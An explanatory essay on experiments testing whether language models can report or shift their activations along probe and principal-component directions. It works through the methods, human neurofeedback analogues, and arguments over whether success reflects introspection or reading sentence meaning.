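# Can language models report or shift their activations along probe directions, and would that be introspection?

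## Activations, probe directions and neurofeedback

As a large language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry a good deal of information about the sentence. A simple statistical classifier can often determine from the activations alone whether the sentence describes a kind act or a cruel one. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether a model can do something similar with its own activations. They show it sentences with scores computed from its activations, then ask it to predict the score of a new sentence or to raise or lower its own score. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) introduced this design, which is based on neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change a signal from their own brain.

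Their models managed both tasks to some degree, and researchers have since debated how they did it. A model that predicts its own score correctly may have some access to its internal state, or it may just have understood the sentence.

### From a sentence to one number

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from the company Meta that appears in several of these experiments, has 32 of them. A layer does not replace the vector. It reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that what travels up the stack is a running sum, the residual stream. For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ does this:

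$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + A_i^{(l)} + M_i^{(l)}$$

Here $A$ is the contribution of attention, the part of the layer that draws on the current and earlier tokens, and $M$ is the contribution of a small network that uses only the current position. Below, "activations" means the values of $h$.

Because of the attention term, a token's activations depend on everything before it in the conversation. The same sentence therefore gives somewhat different activations after different instructions. Without this difference, a model could not control its activations on a sentence that an experimenter has fixed. At layer 0, before any attention, the vector holds little more than the token's identity, so a classifier can't predict anything from layer 0 that it couldn't predict from the words themselves.

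A sentence of fifteen tokens has fifteen vectors at every layer. Ji-An and colleagues average them into one:

$$\bar h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(l)}$$

That still leaves thousands of numbers. To reduce these to one, the experimenter picks a direction, a fixed vector $w$ of the same length, and takes the dot product $a = w \cdot \bar h$, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The result, $a$, is called the projection. For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, a sentence with activations (2, −1, 3) and a direction (0.5, 1, 1) gives 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. A second sentence with activations (2, −3, 1) gives −1, so the first lies further along the direction. Differences at right angles to $w$ don't affect the projection, so two sentences with nothing else in common can have the same $a$. The target direction is the one along which the model must report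 or shift its activations.

### Where the directions come from

One source of directions is a probe, a simple classifier that someone trains to predict a property from activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 used linear classifiers to see what information each layer of a network held. The usual choice is logistic regression. It takes the activations of some hundreds of sentences that people have already labelled, say as morally acceptable or not, and looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

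$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \bar h + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for one kind of sentence and near 0 for the other. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give a pair from the moral dataset that Ji-An and colleagues used: "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and the same sentence with "hated". A good probe puts these on opposite sides. Its weights $w$ are then a direction, and the projection onto it works as a rough morality score.

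Principal components are computed without labels. The activation vectors of many sentences form a cloud of points. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud spreads widest, the second is the widest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Later components capture less of the difference among sentences, and component 512 captures very little. Because nobody decides what a component means, it may track topic, sentence length or nothing that anyone can name. Ji-An and colleagues found that most components overlapped little or not at all with their morality direction, and read this as a sign that the components lack a clear meaning. That inference seems too quick, because a direction can be unrelated to morality and still follow some other feature of the text.

 

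Put plainly, the missing overlap rules out morality as the meaning of a component and leaves every other meaning open.

An accurate probe shows only that the activations carry information about a property. The model may not use that information, which can be "leftover" from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from a vision model that counts objects in pictures. In the final layer, a probe on the image patches that contain the objects recovers the count accurately, even though those patches no longer causally influence the model's answer. The same patches do influence the answer in the middle layers, where the probe does poorly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar for models that answer true or false, where many of the features that a probe weights heavily do not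 drive the answer.

A projection is a number that the researcher computes, and the model itself may not compute it. If a model fails to report the number, it may lack introspection, or the number may play no part in how the model works.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

These experiments mostly leave the model's weights unchanged and rely on in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given the prompt "sparrow 1, hammer 0, trout 1, kettle 0, beetle", a capable model continues with 1, even though nobody has told it that 1 stands for animals. Because its weights haven't changed, what it picked up doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

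In neurofeedback experiments, the labels come from the model's own activations. If the target direction is a morality probe, kind sentences mostly get a 1 and cruel ones mostly get a 0. The model may well label the next sentence correctly, but so could a person who had read the same examples and knew nothing about activations. Most of the dispute over these experiments comes from this problem.

### Neurofeedback in people and monkeys

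In neurofeedback, a device measures some aspect of a person's brain activity, and a computer reduces the measurement to a single number. The person sees this number on a screen, for instance as the height of a bar, and tries to change it. In a simple example from *The Impact of Visual Feedback Design on Self-Regulation Performance and Learning*, Baecke, Lützkendorf and Bernarding (2026) had nine adults use a thermometer-style bar to regulate the activity of their sensorimotor cortex.

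The closest human analogue to the language-model experiments is decoded neurofeedback, in which the feedback comes from a classifier much like a probe. In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues showed ten people striped patches at three orientations while a functional MRI scanner recorded activity in their early visual cortex, and trained a classifier to identify the orientation from the recordings. Later, with no patches shown, participants saw a green disc and had to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" to make it as large as possible, for a cash bonus. The disc's size showed the classifier's estimate of how likely it was that the current brain activity matched one orientation, which the researchers had picked at random for each person and kept secret.

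The match started around chance, rose above it within the first day, and on average stayed above it over the five or ten days of training. Afterwards the participants were also better at recognising their target orientation in a faint image. None of them could say anything close to what the disc had measured, and when asked to pick their orientation out of the three, they did no better than guessing. *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions* (Huang, 2016) disputes the claim that visual cortex itself had changed, and explains the improvement by better decision-making. This objection doesn't affect the finding relevant here, that people learned to evoke the pattern.

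Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, used the method to reduce a learned fear response. They gave 17 people mild electric shocks along with red and green gratings until both colours produced a fear response. Over three further days, the participants enlarged a disc whose size depended on how closely activity in their visual cortex matched its response to one of the two colours, the target, while the screen showed only grey gratings. The average match was 50.2% on the first day, which is chance, then 58.9% and 57.2%. The shift was modest, but the fear response to the target colour, measured by skin conductance, ended up lower than the response to the other colour. These participants did not know what they had been doing either.

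People can also control brain activity on a much finer scale, down to single neurons. In *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*, Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021) worked with 11 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The firing rate of one neuron set the height of a red square on a screen, and the patient had to lift the square above a line and hold it there for half a second. Each trial ran until the patient succeeded, so success alone was weak evidence of control, since a random burst of firing could produce it. Patel and colleagues therefore counted a session as learning only if the neuron's average or peak firing rate rose during the session, which happened in 10 of 17 sessions. In those 10, the neuron's firing also became less synchronised with that of nearby neurons, which suggests that the patients were not just exciting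 the whole area.

Monkeys learn to produce some patterns of brain activity more easily than others. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, let two rhesus monkeys steer a cursor with signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex. The neurons did not vary independently, and about ten dimensions, which the researchers call the intrinsic manifold, captured most of their shared variation. The researchers then changed the rule that turned brain activity into cursor movement. The monkeys regained control of the cursor if the new rule needed only patterns from inside the manifold, but their control stayed poor throughout the hours-long session if it needed patterns from outside. Both kinds of rule had disrupted their performance equally at first. Ji-An and colleagues see a parallel in their language models, which handled the leading principal components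 better than the later ones.

The comparison with people has limits. Ji-An and colleagues point out that human training takes hours or days, long enough for connections between neurons to change, whereas in-context learning changes no weights. Shibata's participants also could not enlarge the disc by putting a striped patch on the screen, but a language model that writes its own sentence can do the equivalent, because the words it writes become input that produces activations. The human results are also a reason to be careful with the word "introspection", since people moved the signal without any idea what it was.

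### Three explanations and two terms

The question is whether a language model can report or shift the projection of its activations onto a direction that an experimenter chose, and whether that would be introspection. A model that succeeds may have access to its internal states, and detect or change the projection without relying on recognising what the text is about. Or it may rely on semantic cues, because the labels follow the meaning of the sentences and the model can learn that pattern from the examples like any other. In tasks that ask for a shift, it may also produce, or prepare to produce, text on the topic that gets the label or score, which would also produce the matching activations.

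Singh and colleagues argue for semantic cues as the explanation. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, argue instead for output on the rewarded topic. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, distinguish two kinds of access. A model might use its activations to choose which sentence to write, or it might change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. Researchers can find one without the other in an experiment.

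Privileged access is a model's ability to learn something about its own state that an observer of its text could not learn equally well. Aoki and colleagues give the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to infer it from your face or words. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also require that the model's method of getting the information be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

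A second-order representation is an internal state that represents something about another internal state, and researchers disagree over whether introspection requires one. Singh and colleagues give sentiment analysis as a contrasting example. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations, as it does for every task, but it represents the review. A second-order representation would be about the model's own processing, for example "my answer was produced by guessing".

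## How projections are turned into labels and prompts

Ji-An and colleagues designed their experiment to separate what a model does with a sentence from what it can report about doing it. Their motivating example came from researchers at Anthropic, who had traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that one of the mechanisms involved estimates the sum as roughly 92. When asked to explain how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of addition and left that mechanism out. Open-ended questions like this can reveal a difference between what a model does and what it reports, but they are a poor way to measure that difference across many internal processes.

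Ji-An and colleagues therefore choose the internal quantity first, by picking a target direction. They compute the projections of a set of sentences onto it and put those sentences in a prompt, each with a label that depends on its projection. In this labelled-example task, the model then has to label a new sentence or imitate one of the labels. They released a first version of the work in May 2025 and published a revised one at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. The basic procedure is the same in both.

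### From a scenario to a label

The sentences come from ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020 to test language models on ordinary moral judgements. Ji-An and colleagues use its commonsense part, in which each sentence is a first-person account of something the speaker did or meant to do, labelled as morally acceptable or not. They drew 1,200 of these sentences, used 600 to find directions and kept the other 600 for the prompts. The split matters because a probe has thousands of weights and can fit 600 sentences very well by relying on accidental features of those sentences.

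To label a scenario, the researchers run it through the model and average its activations at one layer into the vector $\bar h$. Two short formulas do the rest:

$$a = w \cdot \bar h \qquad\qquad y = H(a - \theta)$$

The first gives the projection, as before. In the second, $\theta$ is a threshold and $H$ is the step function, which equals 1 if the number in the brackets is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The researchers set $\theta$ to the median projection, so half the sentences get a 1 and half get a 0. A model that always answers 1 is right about half the time.

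Take an invented sentence of two tokens, in a model whose vectors have three entries. The token vectors are (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2), and their average is (2, 1, 1). With $w$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is

$$a = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 2.0$$

If the median is 1.5, then $a - \theta = 0.5$ and the label is 1. Changing the second token's vector to (1, 0, 2) would make the average (1, 1, 1) and the projection 1.4, just under the median, so the label would become 0. Changing only that vector's third entry would not affect the projection, because the third entry of $w$ is zero.

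Projecting each token and then averaging gives the same answer as averaging first. The two tokens of the original sentence have projections of 2.2 and 1.8, which average to 2.0. So a single word with an extreme projection can determine the label of a short sentence.

A binary label doesn't record how far a projection is from the median. Sentences at 1.51 and 9 both get a 1, while a sentence at 1.49 gets a 0. In another variant, Ji-An and colleagues sort the projections into eight ordered levels, four for negative values and four for positive ones. They place the boundaries at quantiles, separately on each side of zero, so the levels reflect rank more than distance. If the only positive projections were 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 4.0, they would get the labels 5, 6, 7 and 8, even though the last is far from the rest. Because the midpoint is zero instead of the median, the two halves may contain different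 numbers of sentences. The results were similar to those with two labels.

### Which directions, and in which models

For the meaningful direction, Ji-An and colleagues train a separate morality probe at each layer, so each layer has its own $w$ and threshold. The same scenario can therefore get a 1 at one layer and a 0 at another. The labels in the prompt also differ somewhat from the human labels in ETHICS. If the probe mistakes a cruel sentence for a kind one, that sentence goes into the prompt with the digit that mostly marks kind sentences. Ji-An and colleagues rightly stress that the model has internal access only to the labels computed from its activations, not to the human ones, but the two sets of labels differ less when the probe is more accurate.

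Seven principal components, numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512, serve as comparisons. Six hundred sentences can vary along at most 599 components, so component 512 is near the end of the list.

Most components overlap little with the probe direction, and geometry makes this almost unavoidable. The components are all at right angles to one another. If $c_k$ is the cosine of the angle between the probe direction and component $k$ (1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular), then

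$$\sum_k c_k^2 \le 1$$

A probe direction spread evenly over 599 components would have a cosine of about 0.04 with each. If it had a cosine of 0.7 with one component, the squares of its other cosines could sum to at most 0.51. Practically any direction, not just a morality probe, would therefore have low overlap with *most* components.

Low overlap also doesn't guarantee unrelated labels. Across the sentences that define the components, the correlation between a sentence's projection on component $k$ and its projection on the probe direction is

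$$r_k = c_k \, \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_w}$$

where $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of projections, with both directions scaled to length 1. Suppose a leading component has a cosine of just 0.1 with the probe, but sentences vary five times as much along it. The correlation is then 0.5, and its labels will often agree with the moral ones. A late component with the same cosine and a tiny spread would have a correlation near zero. This could be part of the reason why models report early components better than late ones, though it would take the actual values of $c_k$ and $\sigma_k$ at each layer to know how large a part.

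Ji-An and colleagues used four models from Meta's Llama 3 family (1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family (1, 3 and 7 billion). All seven are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further to follow instructions in a chat. The researchers chose such models partly because they expected them to do better at the task, and partly to study activations tied to the assistant role, in which people use these systems.

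The published version adds three datasets: one of true and false factual statements, one that tests for happiness and sadness, and one on sycophancy, the tendency to favour a user's beliefs over the truth. ETHICS remains the main dataset, but the researchers replicated their results on the other three. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on something peculiar to moral scenarios. It helps less in distinguishing introspection from reading the text, because a person could also guess all of these properties fairly well from the text alone.

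### What goes into the prompt

The prompt is a chat between a user and an assistant, and it opens with a system prompt, a block of general instructions. In the system prompt, the researchers tell the model that it will perform a classification task, answering an instruction in each turn and then giving a digit, 0 or 1. They describe this digit as a score for "the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence", and ask the model to work out what determines the score.

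In each example that follows, the user's message is "Say something", the assistant's message is a scenario from the dataset, and the label comes after it in brackets. The user's message is deliberately bland because a message like "Say something that is immoral" would reveal what the direction tracks, and the model could then ignore the labels.

The phrase "when speaking each sentence" is inaccurate, because the model did not speak any of them. The researchers placed the scenarios in the assistant's messages, a technique known as prefilling, and the model processes them as if they were its own earlier replies. The word "brain" doesn't help the model find the direction. The model could follow the instructions by treating the task as ordinary sentence sorting, which is roughly how the prompt introduces it.

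The number of examples, $N$, is either 0 or a power of two from 2 to 256. The researchers sample the sentences at random, and all the labels in one prompt come from the same direction. When $N$ = 0, nothing in the prompt identifies the direction, so this is the baseline.

The labels alone don't determine the direction, so Ji-An and colleagues' statement that a capable model can infer it from them can't be literally right. The vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, and when there are fewer examples than entries, practically any assignment of 0s and 1s fits some direction. Whatever labels the researchers choose for 256 sentences, infinitely many directions would produce them, and many of those directions would give the next sentence different labels. A model that labels the next sentence correctly must therefore be biased towards some patterns before it sees the examples, perhaps those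 with a clear meaning or those along which sentences differ most. Comparing the probe with the components is useful because it shows which directions a model can easily pick out from a few hundred labels.

### Three tasks

In the reporting task, the prompt ends with a new scenario in the assistant's message, and the model has to supply its label. The researchers read the answer from the model's logits, the raw scores that determine how likely each possible next token is, at the point where the label would come. If the logit for "1" is at least as high as the logit for "0", the answer counts as 1. They place the whole conversation in a single prompt and read out an answer for each sentence, which saves a lot of computation. This does not leak the correct labels, because the model can use only earlier tokens at each position.

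The two control tasks start with the same kind of examples, but the system prompt also introduces an imitation task. In the last user message, the researchers tell the model to imitate the behaviour of label 0 or label 1 in its reply, without copying an existing example.

In explicit control, the model writes the reply itself. The researchers then average the activations over that sentence and project them onto the target direction, as they did for the examples. If the model has inferred that label 1 goes with kindness, it can simply write a kind sentence.

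Implicit control uses the same instruction but removes that option, because the researchers fill in the reply with a random scenario from the dataset. They then compare the scenario's projection when the instruction is to imitate label 1 with its projection when the instruction is to imitate label 0. The scenario's words are the same in both cases, so any difference in projection must come from the text before it. Suppose the invented sentence from earlier has a projection of 2.3 after one instruction and 1.8 after the other. Both values are above the median of 1.5, so the sentence would be labeled 1 either way, but the difference of 0.5 still counts as a shift.

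In both tasks, the researchers measure the shift as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average projections under the two instructions divided by their pooled standard deviation. For each model, they test five layers, evenly spaced from bottom to top, with eight directions and nine values of $N$. They run each of the 360 combinations 100 times with freshly sampled sentences.

Unlike a participant in neurofeedback, the model gets only one attempt and no score for it. In the experiments by Shibata and colleagues, the green disc changed size in response to the participant's latest attempt, and the participant could try again. The model receives feedback only on sentences that other people wrote, so the task is closer to studying worked examples than to practising with feedback. Ji-An and colleagues list multiple attempts among the extensions they would like to see.

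### Swapping the digits

A model may react to the digits themselves, whatever the examples show. People give good things high scores, so a model trained on their writing might produce slightly warmer text whenever it has to imitate "1". If the kind sentences happened to be labeled 1, this effect would look like the model controlling its activations.

Ji-An and colleagues remove the problem in the control tasks by running both assignments of the digits. In half the runs, sentences below the threshold get 0 and those above it get 1, and in the other half the digits are swapped. Under each assignment, the model has to imitate 0 in some runs and 1 in others, which makes four conditions.

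The numbers in the last column of the table below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that A is the high side of the direction, that imitating a group moves the projection by 0.3 towards that group, and that the digit itself adds 0.2 if it is 1 and subtracts 0.2 if it is 0.

| Label on A | Label on B | Label to imitate | Group to resemble | Change in projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
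| 0 | 1 | 0 | A | +0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | B | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A | +0.5 |

With A always labelled 1, the difference between imitating A and imitating B would be 1.0, which is far too large. With A always labelled 0 it would be 0.2, which is too small. Averaging over both assignments gives +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B, a difference of 0.6, and the effect of the digits has dropped out. (This works exactly only if the two effects simply add up, as they do here.)

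Swapping the labels does not control for the meaning of the sentences. Under either assignment, a model can detect that the kind sentences all carry the same digit and write another kind sentence, or prepare to write one. Counterbalancing shows that the model has learned from how the sentences and labels are paired, but what it has learned could still be about the text.

### What the model has to go on

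The model receives the instructions, the scenarios and a digit after each scenario, all as text. The researchers compute the digits beforehand. They never show the model its activations as numbers or tell it which layer they measured, what the direction is or what threshold they used. The model produces activations as it processes each scenario, and those could in principle help it work out the labels. But it could also look for what the scenarios marked 1 have in common.

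Aoki and colleagues object that a third party who reads the prompt can infer what the model is supposed to control, so the target is not privileged, and success might come from what they call "superficial mechanisms". The objection applies most clearly to the morality probe. For a late principal component, a human reader might see no pattern in the text, but there could still be one.

Ji-An and colleagues have described how their method relates to ordinary in-context learning in two different ways. In the first version of the paper, they say they do not claim to have found metacognitive abilities beyond those that standard in-context learning already involves. They say their method adds precision, because the experimenter knows exactly which internal quantity the labels refer to. In the main text of the NeurIPS version, they go further and argue that because the labels come from internal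 states and not from an outside source, models can't fall back on patterns memorised from training data and "must rely on mechanisms that can monitor corresponding internal states".

The more modest version seems right to me as a description of the design, and the stronger one does not follow from it.

 

A label can come from an internal measurement and still be predictable without one. Suppose a doctor photographs your meals and marks each picture with a 1 if your blood sugar rose sharply afterwards and a 0 if it didn't. No one could produce those labels without measuring your blood sugar, but after twenty pictures you or anyone else at the table could predict the next one by checking whether there is cake on the plate.

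## Predicting the label of a new sentence

After reading a few hundred labelled scenarios, a model can label the next one with accuracy well above chance when the labels come from the morality probe, and less accurately when they come from a principal component. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that language models can monitor some of their own activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the task with two controls and found that a simple classifier could do as well as the model using only the words.

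### Scoring the answer

The researchers count whichever digit has the higher logit as the model's answer. If $\Delta$ is the logit for "1" minus the logit for "0", and no other token counts, the model's probability for "1" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

A difference of 2 gives label 1 a probability of 88%, and a difference of 0.1 gives it 52.5%. Both count as an answer of 1, so the confident answer and the near-guess count equally toward accuracy. Ji-An and colleagues also report cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. Lower is better. If the label is 1, the confident answer scores 0.13, the near-guess 0.64, and a coin flip 0.69. If the label is 0, the confident answer scores 2.13.

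This method also prevents the model from declining to answer. In an ordinary conversation, it might reply that it has no access to its activations. Here it always gives one of two digits, and a slight preference for the correct one is enough for it to answer correctly.

### Which labels the model learns first

In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rises and cross-entropy falls with more examples. Accuracy climbs fastest for the morality direction, then levels off above that for the principal components. The model does better on early components than on late ones. Ji-An and colleagues attribute this order to how clear a direction's meaning is and how much the activations vary along it. They found the same pattern with other models and datasets, although accuracy also depended on the dataset.

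Meaning could speed up learning by narrowing the choice of rules. Suppose a model starts with a thousand equally likely rules for the digits. One rule, "kind or cruel", fits 90% of the labels, and the other 999 do no better than a coin flip. Each example that fits the moral rule multiplies its odds against the others by 1.8, and each misfit divides them by 5. On average, it takes about 19 examples for the moral rule to become as likely as all the others together. After a few dozen more, the model is nearly certain of the moral rule, and its accuracy stops improving.

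The accuracy of a model that sorts sentences by morality would stay flat at 90%, because the probe's labels don't follow the moral rule on the other 10%. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help. We would therefore expect a model that reads the text to plateau below perfect accuracy.

Sentences on which the probe and the human labels disagree would make a good test of whether a model reads its own projection or judges the scenario. Its answers should match the probe's labels in the first case and the human labels in the second. Matching the probe would not prove that the model reads its projection, however. The probe may misclassify a scenario because the model represents it oddly, and the model's moral judgement could then go wrong in the same way.

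The advantage of early components has a fairly ordinary explanation too. Many learning methods prefer small weights, because large ones tend to fit accidents in the examples. Ridge regression, a standard method of this kind, adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. For a component along which the activations have variance $\sigma^2$, it recovers roughly this fraction of the correct weight after $N$ examples:

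$$\frac{N\sigma^2}{N\sigma^2 + \lambda}$$

With $N$ = 100 and $\lambda$ = 100, a component with a variance of 25 gets 96% of its weight and a component with a variance of 0.1 gets 9%. The labels of a hundred sentences will also correlate slightly, by chance, with some of the higher-variance components. The resulting weights multiply much larger numbers, so their effect on the prediction can easily exceed that of the small correct weight.

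Llama may not work exactly like this, but any learner with a similar preference would do better on early components, whether it used its own activations or a summary of the words. So we can't tell from the order of the curves which of the two Llama uses.

### Differences between layers

"Layer" here means the layer whose activations supply the labels. The model always produces its answer at the final layer. Ji-An and colleagues found that accuracy on a given component differs between layers, and that the components' overlap with the morality direction does not explain the differences. They infer that something besides meaning and variance must affect reporting.

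A simpler possibility is that components at different layers track different features of the text, and that a model finds some of these features easier to predict than others. The researchers compute the components separately at each layer, so component 4 at layer 8 and component 4 at layer 24 share a rank but may have nothing else in common. One might follow sentence length and the other whether the scenario involves a family member.

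Unlike the output of earlier layers, the last layer's output at a sentence's tokens never reaches the position where the model gives its answer. Attention at each layer reads earlier tokens' activations from the layer below, and no layer comes after the last. The last layer's activations are used only to predict the next word, which the experimenter has already chosen in a prefilled sentence.

No later layer can read the last layer's activations, so a model that correctly reports a label from that layer can't have read the projection itself. It must have used something related, either the activations one layer down, which differ only by the last layer's contribution, or the meaning of the sentence. More examples can't remove this limit on direct access. The limit doesn't apply to labels from middle layers, because later layers can read their output.

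### The ideal observer

Ji-An and colleagues tested how much the model could improve by comparing it with an "ideal observer", a logistic regression trained on all of the model's activations to predict the same labels. The regression did much better than the model. They take this to mean that the activations are accessible in principle but that the model can report only some of them, and they liken it to earlier evidence that language models hold more factual knowledge than they express in their answers.

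Calling the logistic regression "ideal" is generous, because it has to learn the direction and the threshold from examples, and an observer who was told both would never make a mistake. It still has two large advantages over the model. It gets the activations as numbers, and its form already assumes that the rule is linear. The model gets sentences and digits and is asked to work out how the score is calculated.

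The gap could therefore arise because a model fails to work out which direction the labels follow, or because it works this out but fails to detect where the new sentence falls along that direction. Only the second would be a failure of monitoring. Similarly, a person who can't tell what the experimenter wants to know may still have a good sense of their own state.

The ideal observer is also the wrong baseline for testing whether the model has privileged access, because it measures how well someone could do with access to everything inside the model. To show privileged access, the model has to predict the label better than someone who has only the text, but it doesn't have to come close to the ideal observer.

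### How many directions can a model report?

Ji-An and colleagues infer from these results that there is a "metacognitively reportable space", approximately spanned by the reportable directions, with far fewer dimensions than the activations. In the published abstract, they suggest more broadly that models can monitor "only a small subset" of their activations.

If the directions a model can report form a "space" in the mathematical sense, the model should also be able to report any weighted sum of them. Success on each direction separately doesn't guarantee that. When a sentence scores +3.0 on one direction and −2.9 on another, the label for their sum depends on a difference of 0.1, which the model didn't need to detect in either separate task.

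Directions that point almost entirely out of the space can also be easy to report. Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with component 1 and 0.95 with component 512, and the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along component 1 and 0.1 along component 512. Component 1 then contributes a standard deviation of 3 to the projection, and component 512 contributes less than 0.1. The labels will match those for component 1 almost perfectly, so a model that can report component 1 will report this direction nearly as well, even though the direction points mostly along component 512, which the model reports poorly.

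Whether a model can report a direction therefore depends on how the sentences are spread out along it, which depends on the sentences as much as on the model. A few hundred recipes would have different leading components from a few hundred moral scenarios, and presumably different reportable directions. The results support the narrower claim that, with a few hundred examples, the models can learn a few of the ways their activations differ across one collection of sentences.

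### A direction without a meaning

Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were learning the classification task behind the labels, which for the morality probe would be judging whether someone did wrong. They tested this by shuffling the scenarios' human labels before training the probe, so that a kind act was as likely to be labeled "wrong" as a cruel one. The shuffled probe still defines a direction, and a model that could read its projections on arbitrary directions could also report its projection on this one.

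They fitted the directions at every layer on 900 scenarios and kept another 600 for the prompts. In each run they drew 500 of the 600, sorted the projections into two groups, and gave the model 0 to 499 labelled examples before asking about the remaining sentences one at a time. They ran this 100 times with Llama-3.1-8B and 50 times with the 70-billion-parameter version, and averaged the results over runs and layers.

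Accuracy was well above chance with the original labels but dropped close to the majority-class baseline with the shuffled ones. This baseline is the accuracy from always giving the more common label. It can be higher than 50% because the researchers formed the two groups by clustering instead of splitting at the median. For example, if 280 of the 500 sentences fall into one group, always choosing that group is right 56% of the time. Singh and colleagues conclude that the result with the original labels is consistent with the model having learned a pattern in what the sentences mean.

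Ji-An and colleagues included late principal components because of the same concern. Shuffling is cleaner because it removes the link to morality by design, so there is no need to guess what component 128 might represent.

But shuffling changes more than the meaning, as the arithmetic of fitting shows. Least squares, a close relative of logistic regression with a simpler solution, gives component $k$ the weight

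$$w_k = \frac{r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation between the labels (coded as +1 and −1, in equal numbers) and the sentences' positions on that component, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation along it. Real moral labels correlate strongly with some components. Shuffled labels correlate with all of them by accident and to about the same extent, roughly 0.03 in size with 900 sentences. A component with a standard deviation of 10 then gets a weight of about 0.003, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets about 0.3, a hundred times as much.

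The fitted direction thus leans towards components along which the activations hardly vary, and low variance is one of the two things that make a direction hard to report. Logistic regression software often penalises large weights, which would reduce this effect. How much the effect matters here depends on the variance along the shuffled directions, which a fair comparison would match to the variance along the original ones.

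The labels would also be hard to learn for a reason that has nothing to do with access. Each component contributes its weight times its spread to the projection, which comes to $r_k$, so hundreds of components influence the label about equally. Imagine an outside observer who has all the activations, rescaled so that every component has the same spread. This observer averages the examples labelled 1, subtracts the average of those labelled 0, and uses the result as its guess at the direction. If the true label depends equally on $D$ independent, normally distributed features, and the observer has seen $N$ examples, its accuracy is approximately

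$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + \pi}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{N}{D}$$

With 900 features and 400 examples, that gives an accuracy of about 66%, so this observer would beat a coin flip by only 16 points even with direct access to the activations. A language model that ends up near the baseline after a few hundred examples is therefore closer to the achievable accuracy than it seems.

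Singh and colleagues address part of this in an appendix, after a reviewer pointed out that the prompts contained too few examples to determine the direction. The Llama models' prompts could not hold enough examples, so the researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B-1M, which is built to handle prompts of up to a million tokens. Accuracy was again high with the original labels and low with the shuffled ones. With as many examples as features, the averaging observer would reach about 71% accuracy, so the failure in the longer prompts is stronger evidence than the failure in the shorter ones. The model may still have failed because it is bad at using thousands of examples, or because the low variance hinders it.

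All of these results are compatible with limited access. Ji-An and colleagues already hold that models can report only a few directions, mainly those with a clear meaning or a lot of variance, and a shuffled direction has no clear meaning and probably not much variance. The test rules out a general ability to read off arbitrary projections, but it doesn't show whether the model succeeded on the morality direction through limited access or by reading about babies and cruelty in the sentences.

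### Predicting the labels from the words

Principal components are computed without labels, so there are none to shuffle. Singh and colleagues instead asked how well an outsider could predict the component labels. Their outsider is an input-only probe, a linear classifier that receives the word embeddings that enter the model at layer 0, averaged over the sentence. Averaging discards word order, so the classifier gets the same input for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", and it has far less information than a person reading the prompt.

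For each layer, the researchers labeled 500 sentences using the first principal component, trained the probe on 100, 200, 300 or 400 of them, and tested it on the rest. The probe's accuracy, averaged over layers, matched or exceeded the language model's with the same number of examples. Results were similar for other components. With the larger Llama model, the probe predicted the first component's labels almost perfectly.

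Averaged word embeddings are a crude summary of a sentence, but they may predict what happens many layers up because both reflect sentence length, one candidate that Singh and colleagues mention. Suppose nearly every scenario contains the token "I", which has a projection of 60, while the other tokens have projections near zero. The average projection is then about 6 for a sentence of ten tokens and 2 for a sentence of thirty, so the labels would separate short sentences from long ones. The contribution of "I" to the averaged word embeddings would shrink in the same way, so the input-only probe would pick up the difference too. A direction can therefore be predictable from the text without having a deep meaning, though this example doesn't show that the first component really follows length.

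For the components, which look less like a topic that a reader could name, the input-only probe measures how much the third party imagined by Aoki and colleagues could infer from the prompt.

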